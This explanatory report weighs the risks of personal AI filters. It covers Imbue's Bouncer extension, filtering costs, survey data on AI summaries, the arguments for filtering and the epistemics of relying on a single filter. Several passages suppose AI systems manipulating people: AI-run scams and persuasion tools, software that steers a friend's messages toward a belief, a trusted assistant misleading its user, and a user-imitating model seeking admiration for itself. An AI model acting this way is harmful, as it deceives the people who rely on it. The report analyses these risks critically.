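# Risks of Letting a Personal AI Filter Everything a Person Sees

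## What is a personal AI filter, and how does it work?

A personal AI filter is software that uses an AI model to process media, such as social media posts, news articles, messages, search results or video, before one user sees it. The filter can leave an item alone, hide it, move it, attach a note to it, or replace it with a rewritten or shortened version. Spam filters, ad blockers and lists of muted words have long done some of this. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, made it possible to write an instruction in ordinary words ("no gloating about money") and have software apply it to posts that contain none of those words. *Noise-Canceling Filters for the Internet are Coming* (Every, 2023) compared the prospect to noise-cancelling headphones and asked what would happen once a feed's algorithm was only a prompt to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

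Full delegation is the extreme case, in which everything the user sees passes through the filter. Nobody has tested it. Someone who filters only part of what they see can still discover what is missing when a friend sends a link or a headline appears on another screen. Under full delegation, the filter screens those links and headlines too.

The provider is the company or person who supplies the model behind the filter and can change it. The filter policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what the filter hides, moves, labels or rewrites. Even when a user writes the policy, its meaning can depend mostly on how the provider's model interprets it. If the policy is to hide "rage politics", for example, the model has to classify each post, including unclear cases such as an angry thread about a hospital closure.

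### How it differs from a feed algorithm and from a chatbot

Social media platforms already choose what people see. X (formerly Twitter) builds its "For You" feed in two stages. A retrieval system picks candidates from a very large pool of posts, and a more precise model then scores and ranks them. The platform chooses the goal, which is often engagement (likes, replies, time spent), and runs the model. With a personal filter, the user sets the goal, at least in part, and the model runs on the provider's servers or the user's device.

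Personal filters and platform feeds are not always clearly distinct. A platform can invite its users to say what they want to see, and Bell (2026) reported in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* that Meta wants Facebook users to do so. Those users would set part of the goal, but the platform would still run the model and have a commercial interest in the result. A company that sells personal filters may also have its own interests. So for any product, it helps to ask separately who chooses the goal and who runs the model.

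A chatbot answers only when someone asks, whereas a filter acts without a request, on material the user did not know was coming. The chatbot user picks the subject, knows that an AI system produced the reply, and still sees everything else unaltered. AI summaries at the top of search results fall between the two, because the user typed a query but did not ask for a summary of the results.

### The pipeline

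Most filters for social feeds run as browser extensions, small add-on programs with permission to alter web pages. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build one. The paper is written for researchers who want to run experiments on people's real feeds without the platform's help, but a consumer product needs much the same components.

1. The extension intercepts the feed. When someone opens X, the browser requests a batch of posts from X's servers, and the extension captures the reply before the browser draws the page. (Some extensions watch the page itself and catch posts as they appear.)
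2. It splits the batch into items. For a feed an item is one post, with its text, images, author and like counts. For an article it might be a paragraph or a sentence.
3. It scores each item against the filter policy. Keyword matching is the simplest method and a language model the most flexible. A designer can chain the two kinds: in one experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues had a small classifier pick out the political posts, and a GPT model then scored only those.
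4. It acts on the items whose scores call for it.
5. It displays the altered page, with any labels or buttons of its own, quickly enough that the user does not notice a delay.

The first step limits what the filter can do, because an extension of this kind works only on posts the platform has already selected. An outside developer usually cannot access the full pool of candidates, which Piccardi and colleagues call the platform's inventory. The extension can therefore remove or demote posts fairly easily but has difficulty promoting good ones. If the platform selects for engagement, the filter may have only high-engagement posts to choose from and never receive the quieter post the user would have liked best. The extension can partly compensate by simulating scrolling to load more posts in advance, or by inserting posts from a list of accounts it monitors. Both take work, and the second may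 need expensive access to data.

A feed is already filtered, so someone who adds a personal filter depends on both filters. A browser extension covers only particular sites in one browser. Software that filtered everything a person sees would have to be built into the operating system or the device, or collect material from many sources and show it on its own page.

### Four actions and the traces they leave

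Hiding is the most drastic of the four actions. Piccardi and colleagues treat it as the extreme form of down-ranking and compare it to ad blocking. A hidden post leaves no trace in the feed, because the next post moves up to fill the gap. A user can learn what the filter hid only if it keeps a list and the user reads it.

Reranking changes the order of items without deleting any. A designer might move every hostile political post down 100 places, or move the worst-scoring posts down the furthest. Every post can still be reached by scrolling, but someone who closes the app after twenty posts won't see one in 120th place. The user can't spot the change by looking, because a feed has no natural order to compare it with.

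An annotation is a label, warning, highlight or note that the filter adds to an item. It leaves the most visible trace of anything the filter does, because the original stays on the screen next to the addition, and a reader who disagrees can ignore the note. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes an ambitious version called "rhetoric highlighting". The software would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from any works the text cites, and run classifiers for particular faults such as selective quotation or loaded language. It would then estimate how serious each fault is and choose which ones to highlight, partly to avoid repeating the same criticism. The reader would see underlining, with a one-line explanation on hovering over it, but would not see which faults the software had left out. A sentence with no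 highlight may therefore be one where the software detected no fault, or one where it detected a fault but rated it too minor to highlight.

Rewriting, which includes summarising, replaces the item. An extension can soften the tone of a post, swap a picture or a link, or change the number of likes shown, and Piccardi and colleagues list all of these as possible experiments. Readers can recognise a summary, though not what it leaves out. A rewritten post can look just like an original one, so unless the filter marks the change and keeps the original one click away, the user cannot easily tell what the named author wrote.

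A product can combine these actions. A log or an "original" button can show users much of what the filter hid or changed, but the provider decides whether to offer either one.

### A working example: Bouncer

Imbue, an AI company in San Francisco, released a filter for X called Bouncer in April 2026. Philipose, an engineer at the company, had given up on the "For You" feed because it was making life worse, but then missed the local politics and events it had also turned up (Philipose, 2026, *Bouncer*). Philipose wanted to remove the bad part and keep the rest. In its *Bouncer* listing on the Chrome Web Store, Imbue invites people to filter "by concept, person, emotion". The extension had 10,000 users there by November 2026.

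Imbue's *Bouncer* is a browser extension that hides posts matching phrases the user types, such as "engagement bait". According to its code repository, a browser function watches the feed for new posts, and an adapter written for X's page layout extracts each post's text, images and metadata. The posts join a queue, and the extension sends them to a language model together with the user's phrases. For each post, the model returns a reason and, if one matches, a category. A matching post fades out and goes onto a list, and the extension stores the result so that it doesn't have to judge the same post again. Clicking "View filtered" opens the list, which shows the reason beside each post and a button to restore it. This leaves a better record than hiding usually does, but the reason comes from the same model that made the decision, so it is more a clue to a mistake than an independent check.

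The default model is Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which Google released with open weights for anyone to download and run. Philipose describes it as a compromise, large enough to follow context and small enough to keep up with someone scrolling. Imbue serves it from its own data centre. Users can also pick a cloud model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or run a smaller one on their own machine. For local use, the repository names three small Qwen models, whereas the November listing names Gemma 4 E2B. When the model changes, the user's phrases stay the same, but the new model may classify different posts as "arrogance", and nothing in the feed would show the difference.

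Users do not have to write the filtering policy themselves. If they click the bin icon on a post they dislike, Bouncer suggests three reasons why it might annoy them, and choosing one hides that post and others like it. This is convenient, but it means that the model proposes the rule as well as applying it, and the user only chooses from its suggestions.

A plain-language filter will accept any phrase, including one that its model cannot judge. Many Bouncer users typed "AI slop" or "AI written", and the software at first relied on a general model to identify such posts. In *Bouncer 2.0* (2026), Imbue concedes that this mostly failed. On earlier benchmarks, models prompted in this way did barely better than chance at recognising machine-written text, and smaller models did worst. In July 2026 Imbue added a detector trained for this task. It separates human from AI text with 99.8% accuracy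 on Imbue's own test set. On RAID, an outside benchmark, it is 96.4% accurate and wrongly flags one human text in a thousand. Its accuracy is lower, at 91.7%, when it must also recognise human text that an AI model has edited. A version that runs entirely on a phone takes about 120 milliseconds per post and is slightly less accurate. Until July, people who had typed "AI written" had a filter that appeared to work, because it faded posts out and gave reasons. A filter for "pessimism" is harder to check, because there is no right answer to test it against.

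Bouncer also changes what X sends. Because the user never sees the posts that Bouncer hides, X's ranking system detects no interest in them and sends fewer posts of that kind. Philipose expects this to take a day or two of use, while Imbue promises it "within hours" in its store listing. Imbue gives no measurements to support either figure. The strength of the effect must depend on which signals X uses, and X can change those. In October 2026, X announced a shift away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

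Imbue presents the retraining as a benefit, and it is one for a user whose policy is right, but it also makes the filter's mistakes harder to check. A post that X no longer sends never reaches Bouncer, so it never appears under "View filtered". If the model has been hiding a kind of post by mistake, X gradually sends fewer of them, and fewer mistakes appear in the list, which looks like improvement. Switching the extension off would not immediately restore the old feed, because X would still be ranking posts by the preferences it inferred while Bouncer was on.

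### What it costs to filter an hour of reading

Classifying a post takes one call to a model. Annotating a text sentence by sentence takes far more, and Forethought worked out how much. A person who spends two minutes on a page reads 30 pages in an hour. With 20 sentences to a page, that makes 600 sentences. If the software makes five calls per sentence, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text, somewhat shorter than words, by which AI companies charge), the hour comes to

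30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens.

Forethought thought five such calls per sentence were probably excessive. It estimated the cost at $1 or more at December 2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with a better model, which would be too expensive for most people to keep the filter running.

A year later, the cost depends even more on the model. OpenRouter lists Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model behind Bouncer, at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for that model. Forethought did not divide its 3 million tokens into input and output, so the table shows the cost if all of them were input, if all were output, and if nine tenths were input. The nine-tenths split seems about right for calls that take in a passage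 and return a short verdict.

| Model | All input | Nine tenths input | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | $0.27 | $0.33 | $0.84 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $6.00 | $8.40 | $30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $24.00 | $33.60 | $120.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $30.00 | $42.00 | $150.00 |

In the middle case, someone who reads for three hours a day would pay about $1 a day with Gemma and about $100 a day with Fable 5.2. Providers charge much less for input that a model has processed recently ($0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the usual price), so reusing the same text across all the calls for a page could cut the larger bills considerably. Filtering video would raise them again.

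Price is therefore no longer the obstacle to constant filtering with a small model, but it is still an obstacle with the best models. At least for now, people who filter everything they read will probably use a model much weaker than the best available. That hardly matters for hiding posts about cryptocurrency, but it is harder to judge whether an article misrepresents the study it cites, and a cheap model may not be able to do it.

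### How near full delegation is in late 2026

Personal AI filters are still far from widespread use, but a milder thing, the unrequested AI summary, has become common. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 77% of US adults said they come across such summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that some of the rise may come from people noticing the summaries more. Results abroad are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, from Argentina to Japan. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 57% of its respondents had seen or used an AI answer in search during the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary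 of a news story.

These summaries are a kind of filter, since a model reads the sources first and the user sees its version at the top of the page. They fall well short of delegation because the ordinary links still appear below. Of the markets that the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) examines, only France did not have Google's AI Overviews by March 2026. Google disables them for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, where errors would be most embarrassing, and shows publishers' own reports instead.

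Far fewer people deliberately go to an AI system for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never do. Across the markets in the Reuters Institute's June study, weekly use rose from 7% to 10%. Pew's finding of a rise in the United States conflicts with Press Gazette's report, based on the same Reuters Institute research, that use was not rising there or in Britain. Part of the difference may be because Pew asked about getting news this way "sometimes", while the Reuters Institute asked about the past week. The two surveys agree on the figure most relevant to delegation, with only 1% of Americans naming chatbots as their preferred way of getting news and only 1% of the Reuters Institute's respondents calling AI their main source.

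The Reuters Institute found that 9% of people across 27 markets use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through to the original source. If these self-reports are accurate, which is doubtful, more than half of the people who get news from chatbots don't often check the original source.

AI agents, which act for their users without step-by-step direction, are less widely used than the talk about them suggests. Simon reports that 14% of respondents had used one for a real task in the previous week and that 67% had not used one at all. Bouncer, which handles a single site, has 10,000 Chrome users. By contrast, 57% of people saw an AI answer in search in a single week. Heavy filtering therefore seems more likely to reach most people as a default in products they already use than as something they install. In that case, the provider would write the first version of the filter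 policy, and many users would never edit it.

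## Why would someone let an AI filter everything?

People who favour personal AI filters give three main reasons. Platforms already filter what everyone sees, and they do it for profit. AI systems may soon produce persuasive material that people can't judge without help. And if software made claims easy to check, people might no longer benefit from lying in public. Only the worry about persuasion is a reason to filter everything. Concern about platforms would justify a better filter on a few feeds, and the hope of discouraging lies would justify public fact-checking.

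### Platforms already filter, for their own ends

In *AgentRecommender*, Sato (2026) repeats common estimates that recommendations account for 35% of Amazon's sales, 80% of the time people spend on Netflix and more than half of what they see on Instagram. A shop's system predicts what a visitor will buy, so it may push goods that merely look good. A video site's system predicts how long people will watch, so it may favour videos that keep delaying their conclusion. Companies fix such faults quickly when customers leave over them. Sato complains that companies have little reason to fix the rest, and that users can do little about them.

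In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) also complain that active users' tastes count for more. A platform trains its model on everyone's behaviour, and active users supply most of it, so someone who visits rarely gets recommendations shaped by people who visit constantly.

Forethought concedes that a feed tuned for engagement reflects something its users want, though often not what they would endorse on reflection. The alternative it proposes would ask people a few days later whether an item had been worth their time, and would accept requests such as "I'm looking to be challenged today". This may be hard to build, because people may misjudge which items did them good, and a developer may need a good system already running to collect the data to train one. Platforms that depend on advertising might also try to block it.

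The argument compares a platform's filter with the user's own, so it holds if the user's own filter is even slightly better by the user's standards. It doesn't justify letting an AI filter everything, because someone who dislikes X's ranking can still read their email themselves.

### What prototypes have achieved

Researchers have built filters that work for the user and tested them on stored records of what people bought, read or watched. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as a shield between the user and the platform. It takes the platform's ranked list and a written instruction, looks up background knowledge where that might help, and reorders the list. A fuller version also keeps a profile of its one user, built without data on anyone else's behaviour. The software predicts which of two items the user chose, is given the right answer, and revises the profile.

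The team used four datasets from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp, with between 2,950 and 11,734 users each. The task was to rank the item each user chose next as high as possible. The fuller version beat the best existing methods by an average of 16.6% across the ranking measures. Xu and colleagues report that it also reduced echo-chamber effects and served infrequent users better.

However, the original datasets contained no instructions, so a language model wrote them from reviews that users had posted about the items they chose. The team removed instructions that gave the item away, but a real user has to say what they want before seeing it. The test also rewards a filter for predicting the user's next choice, even one the user later regrets, and platforms already try to do roughly the same thing.

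Sato's system follows the platform's links to reach items the platform left off its list. When the user opens a film's page, the software reads the ten related films the platform suggests. A language model picks one that looks useful for the user's request, and the software opens that film's page in the background and adds the films suggested there to a pool. After eight rounds, the model chooses ten films from the pool.

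To test this, Sato built stand-in platforms from public data on films, music artists and household goods, and ran the software for 100 randomly chosen users. Sato gave the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only the items' names, with release years removed from film titles. Sato compared the software with Xu and colleagues' code, which they published as iAgent.

| What the user asked for | Platform's list | Reordering only (iAgent) | Sato's system |
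|---|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% of lists | 0% of lists | 68% of lists |
| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five products under $19.99 and five at or above it | 16% of lists | 16% of lists | 64% of lists |

iAgent matched the platform exactly, because shuffling ten items leaves the same ten. Even one extra page lookup improved the results a good deal. For household goods the success rate levelled off at around 60% however many pages the software opened, and Sato puts this down to the difficulty of guessing a price from a product's name.

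These scores count labels and don't measure whether anyone would have liked the ten items. No live users took part. Sato gives news balanced between political parties as one motivating example, but the experiments used films, music and housewares, where nobody is trying to mislead the model about an item's age or price. Neither team measured whether a filter leaves its user with truer beliefs, as a defence against persuasion would have to.

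### Persuasion that outruns unaided judgment

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) describes phoning a great-aunt to ask about borrowing a driveway and finding her voicemail full every time. She had let it fill up on purpose. After too many phone scams, she was no longer confident of handling calls alone and screened everything through a daughter. Branwen asks why anyone else should expect to cope with the scams of a few years from now, when AI systems will be running them. The aunt had more or less adopted full delegation for the telephone, but this also meant that a relative with a harmless question couldn't get through.

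*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) set out the wider worry when GPT-3 was new. A human propagandist learns slowly from few, noisy results, while software could learn from millions of conversations which argument to try on which kind of person. Even a small advantage, such as messages that spread 10% better, might be enough. Kokotajlo still expected persuasion to improve slowly and defences to improve alongside it, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. The essay treats chatbots that can hold a long conversation as a possibility, and they have since arrived. Kokotajlo also thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. That matters for the design of filters, because software that checks items one at a time will pass a set of true stories chosen to mislead.

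People also have a reason to adopt filters before powerful persuasion arrives. If they wait, whoever controls the persuasive systems can influence which filters they come to trust. Reliable filters adopted earlier can protect them from that persuasion, but adopting early means relying on filters while they are still poor.

Fear of manipulation could itself cause harm. People who believe that other groups' AI systems can change their minds have a reason to block rival views altogether, for their children as well as themselves. Each group might then use filters that admit only its own material, and groups with different beliefs would have no way to argue with each other, even if nobody intended that.

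Strangers may also be less of a danger than an assistant the user trusts. Humans evolved among others who wanted to mislead them, so a short exchange with someone they distrust shouldn't easily change how they act. Friends and partners probably influence them far more. If an assistant gives good advice on everyday matters for a year, its user may come to trust it as they would a friend, even on questions where they can't check the answer. The people who delegate the most to an assistant would then be the most vulnerable to being misled by it.

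### Can a filter tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. A filter can check a quotation against its source, but it has no similar way to check an argument about whether a war is just. Developers can train a model to persuade people on such questions by asking them whether they felt persuaded, but they can't easily train it to be right, because people don't agree on how to grade the answers.

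If AI models can't learn to tell manipulation from correct ideas, the remaining defence is a closed bubble, in which a person communicates only with trusted people and AI systems. The bubble would keep out manipulation, but also any correct idea that its members did not already have.

A more hopeful view is that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose an attacker drafts a thousand messages, predicts how each would affect the reader, and sends the most effective one. A filter with an equally good model of the reader can make the same prediction and warn about it. A little notation makes this more exact. Let X be the conclusion that the reader would reach after ideal reflection. The filter has an estimate of X, and revises it after seeing a message M and the reader's reaction to M. If the filter revises consistently, then on average

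expected estimate of X after M and the reaction = estimate of X before them.

An attacker who has no information the filter lacks therefore can't choose a message M that will predictably push the filter's estimate one way. If M reliably shifts what the reader says, the filter gives less weight to it. This protects the filter's estimate, but the reader is safe only if the filter also withholds M or explains what is wrong with the message.

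The assumption that a filter will know as much as an attacker is weak. An attacker can spend heavily on one message and send it to a million people, while each user has to pay for filtering everything they read, probably with a cheap model. Deposits might offset this advantage. If strangers had to put down money before contacting someone, and lost it when a message proved harmful, an attack would cost them money even when the filter detected it too late.

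A slow attack would be harder to catch. For example, software that writes a friend's messages about religion might draft several replies the friend could plausibly have sent, and always send the one that most promotes a particular belief. No single message would look wrong, so the filter would have to detect a drift over many of them. It could model what the friend would normally say and flag departures from that, but then someone who had sincerely changed their mind would look like the victim of an attack. Their own AI system might warn them that their friends' filters would flag the new view if they voiced it. The filters' predictions would then partly determine what people felt able to tell each other.

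### Making dishonesty expensive

Forethought's argument about honesty concerns how speakers behave once they know their audience can check their claims. It describes two patterns a society can settle into. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, so a suspected lie stands out and somebody finds it worth investigating. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people lie so often that nobody bothers to punish it, which makes lying advantageous. Either pattern can sustain itself, as high or low levels of corruption do, and a technology that changes how hard it is to check claims might tip a society from one to the other.

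In the simplest version, a lie pays only if

gain from the lie > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

If a pundit would lose twenty times as much from being exposed as they would gain from exaggerating, exaggeration stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 5%. Partial checking can therefore change behaviour, as long as exposure does enough harm.

The checking may be affordable. Forethought estimated in December 2025 that a good model could check a post and draft a corrective note for one to ten cents. That is a lot for a single reader but trivial when thousands share it. Forethought also proposed software that would collect a public figure's past statements and compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with events, and promises with actions. This might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person, and many readers could share the result.

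Much of the benefit would go to people who use no filter at all, because they would hear fewer lies. That makes filters attractive for a society but gives an individual little reason to install one. Forethought accepts that most people won't seek them out. It suggests selling them like antivirus software, building them into platforms and browsers, or supplying them to experts whom other people already rely on.

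The argument also depends on exposure being public. When a note is visible, the speaker and the audience can see what was wrong, and anyone can dispute it. If private filters hid the same post, the speaker would lose some readers without learning why, and might experiment until something got through. So the argument favours shared annotation over private hiding, and doesn't support sending everything through a personal filter. Even shared ratings could fail. Forethought expects unreliable speakers to attack the ratings and perhaps launch rival ones, and a speaker whose audience trusts only a friendly rater has little to fear from exposure. Forethought also thinks AI could make the whole situation much worse.

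### A filter that imitates its user

Each of these arguments assumes that the filter serves its user, and Branwen's proposal is meant to ensure that it does. Branwen argues that chatbot companies train one personality for everybody and stand to earn more by replacing workers than by making them more capable. A "guardian angel" would instead be a model trained to imitate one person's personality, values and preferences, so that its interests match the user's as closely as possible. Among other jobs, it would screen all of the user's messages for scams and propaganda, including campaigns in which many fake sources support each other.

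The model would first train on the person's emails, chat logs and other writing until it could predict what they would say. It would then keep training as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation, so that it didn't repeat mistakes the user had corrected. Several versions could run side by side, and when their predictions differed, the software would prompt the user for an answer and train on it. Branwen expects many questions at first, falling to a few hard ones a day. Continual training takes at least three times as much computation per word as reading alone, because the training step takes about twice as much as reading. Branwen says designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month.

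Branwen also expects such a model to resist instructions hidden in incoming text. A general assistant has to take orders from anyone, whereas a model of one person would have no more reason to obey a strange email than that person would. Critics doubt this, since an attacker could plant false evidence about what the user prefers. No test has settled the question. *Guardian Angels* describes a prototype planned for summer 2026, which would be trained on about a gigabyte of Branwen's writing, but it reports no results.

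Branwen calls the model trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal", meaning the user. That conclusion seems hasty, because many desires refer to the person who has them, so a model that copied someone's wish for admiration might seek admiration for itself. The model is also supposed to improve on what its user would have produced, and the improvement has to come from somewhere other than the user. An exact copy would be a problem too, particularly as a filter, because if a reader habitually skips evidence against a favourite theory, the copy will learn to skip it for them.

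People's values are inconsistent, too. Someone addicted to sports betting wants to see the odds and also wants to stop. Someone with doubts about their religion may want help staying in it one month and help leaving it the next, and the articles a filter lets through in between could determine whether they stay. Branwen proposes asking the user, and asking again whenever the model is unsure. This works when the model lacks information, but a divided user's answer depends on when the question comes, and somebody has to choose that moment. Forethought's delayed ratings would favour the user's calmer judgment. That is probably sensible, but it means a designer decides which of the user's wishes should count. Branwen's principles rule out guiding users in ways that don't derive from the users themselves, and it is hard to see how any design could avoid doing so here.

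Other critics object that the user would have very little to do, and would have to hope that a model increasingly more capable than they are stayed loyal. Branwen sees every interruption as a drawback but also distrusts a model that never asks the user anything, and argues that a few difficult questions hold a person's attention better than a stream of routine approvals. With writing, the user would still have real work to do, since Branwen imagines the model producing up to three essays a day, which leaves about 160 minutes to read, criticise and spot-check each one.

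Forethought uses the name "guardian angel" for something much milder, such as software that notices an angry email before it goes out and suggests waiting. Users still read their own messages and make their own decisions. Forethought warns that outsourcing decisions entirely could gradually disempower humanity if people took it too far.

Branwen's reply is less convincing for a filter than for writing, because a writer can compare a draft with what they know from other sources. A user who lets the model filter everything has no other sources, so they would answer the model's questions based on what it had let through, and the model would then train on those answers.

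## What can a person know when all evidence passes through one filter?

Nearly everyone holds beliefs they couldn't back up alone. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the studies, and many couldn't judge them if they had. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person or system for beliefs one can't check oneself. If it is usually harmless, relying on a good filter as one's only source might be harmless too, and anyone who objects to full delegation has to explain how it differs from ordinary dependence.

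### Why depending on others is usually reasonable

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a layperson, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, has investigated it. B hasn't done the research, may be unable to do it, and may not understand A's reasons. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational if B has good reason to think that A has good reasons. B's grounds are odd because learning that A has evidence only shows B that A knows the subject, and doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. A chain of people relying on one another must also end with someone who has the evidence.

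Hardwig thinks people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than people who deferred to experts. He therefore thinks a patient shouldn't read up on a disease and then make their own diagnosis. Experts depend on each other in the same way. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more on a third of it. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper.

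So relying on a filter one doesn't understand isn't irrational in itself. But Hardwig's layperson can still check up on experts. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors. As Hardwig points out, the patient then relies on those doctors, but they might disagree with the cardiologist. A layperson can also reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and will detect a colleague's bias.

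To use these checks, people have to keep track of who told them what, which psychologists call source monitoring. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that this lets people compare sources and discount unreliable ones. They worry that when an AI system searches for, filters, summarises and presents information in a single interface, readers get fewer chances to adjust how much they trust each source.

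### When every check comes through the filter

Under full delegation, the user can't reach other sources except through the filter. A user who suspects that it hides criticism of its provider can search for complaints, message a friend or look up an auditor's report, but the filter processes everything they get back.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say the user is 80% sure that the filter is reliable, and an outside auditor gives good reports to 90% of reliable filters and 20% of unreliable ones. If the user reads a good report on paper, their confidence should rise to

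(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.95.

Now suppose the report arrives through the filter, and an unreliable filter would display a good report 90% of the time whatever the auditor wrote. The second 0.2 in the denominator becomes 0.9, and the answer is 0.8, which is where the user started. Even a genuine report therefore gives the user no evidence about the filter.

A person can still discover some faults through the filter. If it removes too much satire because its model is bad at recognising jokes, sober articles about the problem will still get through. However, the person can't discover a fault this way if it hides both the evidence and the complaints about its removal. Deliberate tampering could cause this, but so could an innocent mistake. A filter told to hide "outrage" may wrongly hide a campaigner's posts, and then hide the angry posts in which supporters object.

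The user also has some evidence that no software processed. They can compare a forecast with the weather, or a restaurant review with the meal. These checks help, but they cover only what the user experiences directly, so a filter that passes them may still be wrong about a distant war.

Unlike Hardwig's expert, who tells a layperson what is true, a filter determines which experts the layperson hears. Hardwig accepts that when experts disagree, a layperson who can't rank them should suspend belief if possible. But someone whose filter shows only one side won't know about the disagreement, so they have no reason to suspend belief.

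### Three favourable reports

Evidence is filtered when someone or something sees a larger set of items and chooses which ones to show. Even when every item shown is genuine, the selection can mislead, and how much it misleads depends on how the filter chooses.

Suppose a person wants to know whether a new treatment for back pain works, and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Ten patients have written reports. Each report has a 0.7 chance of being favourable if the treatment works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. The filter shows the person three reports, all favourable.

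If the filter picked them at random, the chance of getting three favourable reports is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 if the treatment works and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 if it doesn't. Since both possibilities started out equally likely, the probability that the treatment works is now

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93.

Suppose instead that the filter always shows three favourable reports whenever it has them. The person will then see three favourable reports whenever at least three of the ten are favourable. To find the chance of that, subtract the chances of there being none, one or two:

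- if the treatment works, 1 − 0.0016 = 0.9984
- if it doesn't, 1 − (0.0282 + 0.1211 + 0.2335) = 0.6172

The probability that the treatment works is therefore

0.9984 / (0.9984 + 0.6172) = 0.62.

Of 1,000 treatments like this one, 500 work. The filter would show three favourable reports for 499 of those, but also for 309 of the 500 that don't work. A person who feels 93% sure each time they see three favourable reports would be right in only 499 of 808 cases, or about 62%.

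A single favourable report picked at random would have raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, which is more than all three selected reports raise it together.

Other policies would give quite different answers from the same three reports.

| How the filter picks what to show | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Three reports at random | 0.93 |
| Three favourable reports whenever it has them | 0.62 |
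| Every favourable report and no others | 0.03 |
| Three reports, using favourable ones only when it runs out of unfavourable ones | over 0.99 |

Under the third policy, three favourable reports mean that the filter has hidden seven unfavourable ones. Someone who asks a filter to hide "negativity" may get something close to this policy. Under the fourth, three favourable reports mean that all ten were favourable.

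The person sees the same screen in all of these cases. To tell them apart, the person needs to know the filter's policy and how many reports it had to choose from. If the filter shows three favourable reports whenever it can, the probability is 0.84 with five reports available and only 0.51 with twenty. On a subject that thousands of people post about, a filter could find three favourable posts whatever the truth was.

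A person who doesn't know the policy can still guess it. If they think the first two policies in the table are equally likely, the answer is 0.68. This is closer to 0.62 than to 0.93 because three favourable reports out of three are a sign of selection, and the person should now be about 81% sure that the filter is selecting. But the person needs some basis for the fifty-fifty guess, and under full delegation most of what they know about the filter comes through the filter.

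Selection can also improve the evidence. Some of the ten reports might come from people who never tried the treatment, and a filter that removed those would leave better evidence than a random draw. The strongest argument for personal filters relies on this kind of selection. The person still needs some reason to think the filter selects for accuracy rather than good news, since either could produce the same three reports.

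### Do people allow for what they can't see?

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this sort of correction when they know the policy. In a Bonn laboratory, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money by estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more numbers, chosen to favour that guess. Someone who had guessed "above" saw all the remaining numbers over 100. If there were fewer than three of these, the computer added lower numbers to make three.

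Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any missing number was below 100, and so 70 on average. A comparison group of 38 people saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one. The main group of 74 had the same information but had to work out the missing numbers themselves.

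In one task, participants saw 150, then 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. Counting each missing number as 70 gives an average of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The comparison group's mean answer was 109.8 and the main group's was 119.4. Enke measured selection neglect, the failure to account for missing information, on a scale from 0 (correcting fully) to 1 (treating the visible numbers as the whole set). Over eight tasks, the main group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the comparison group.

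About half of the participants used a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected exactly for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A filter's users might divide similarly, in which case an average level of caution would describe hardly any of them.

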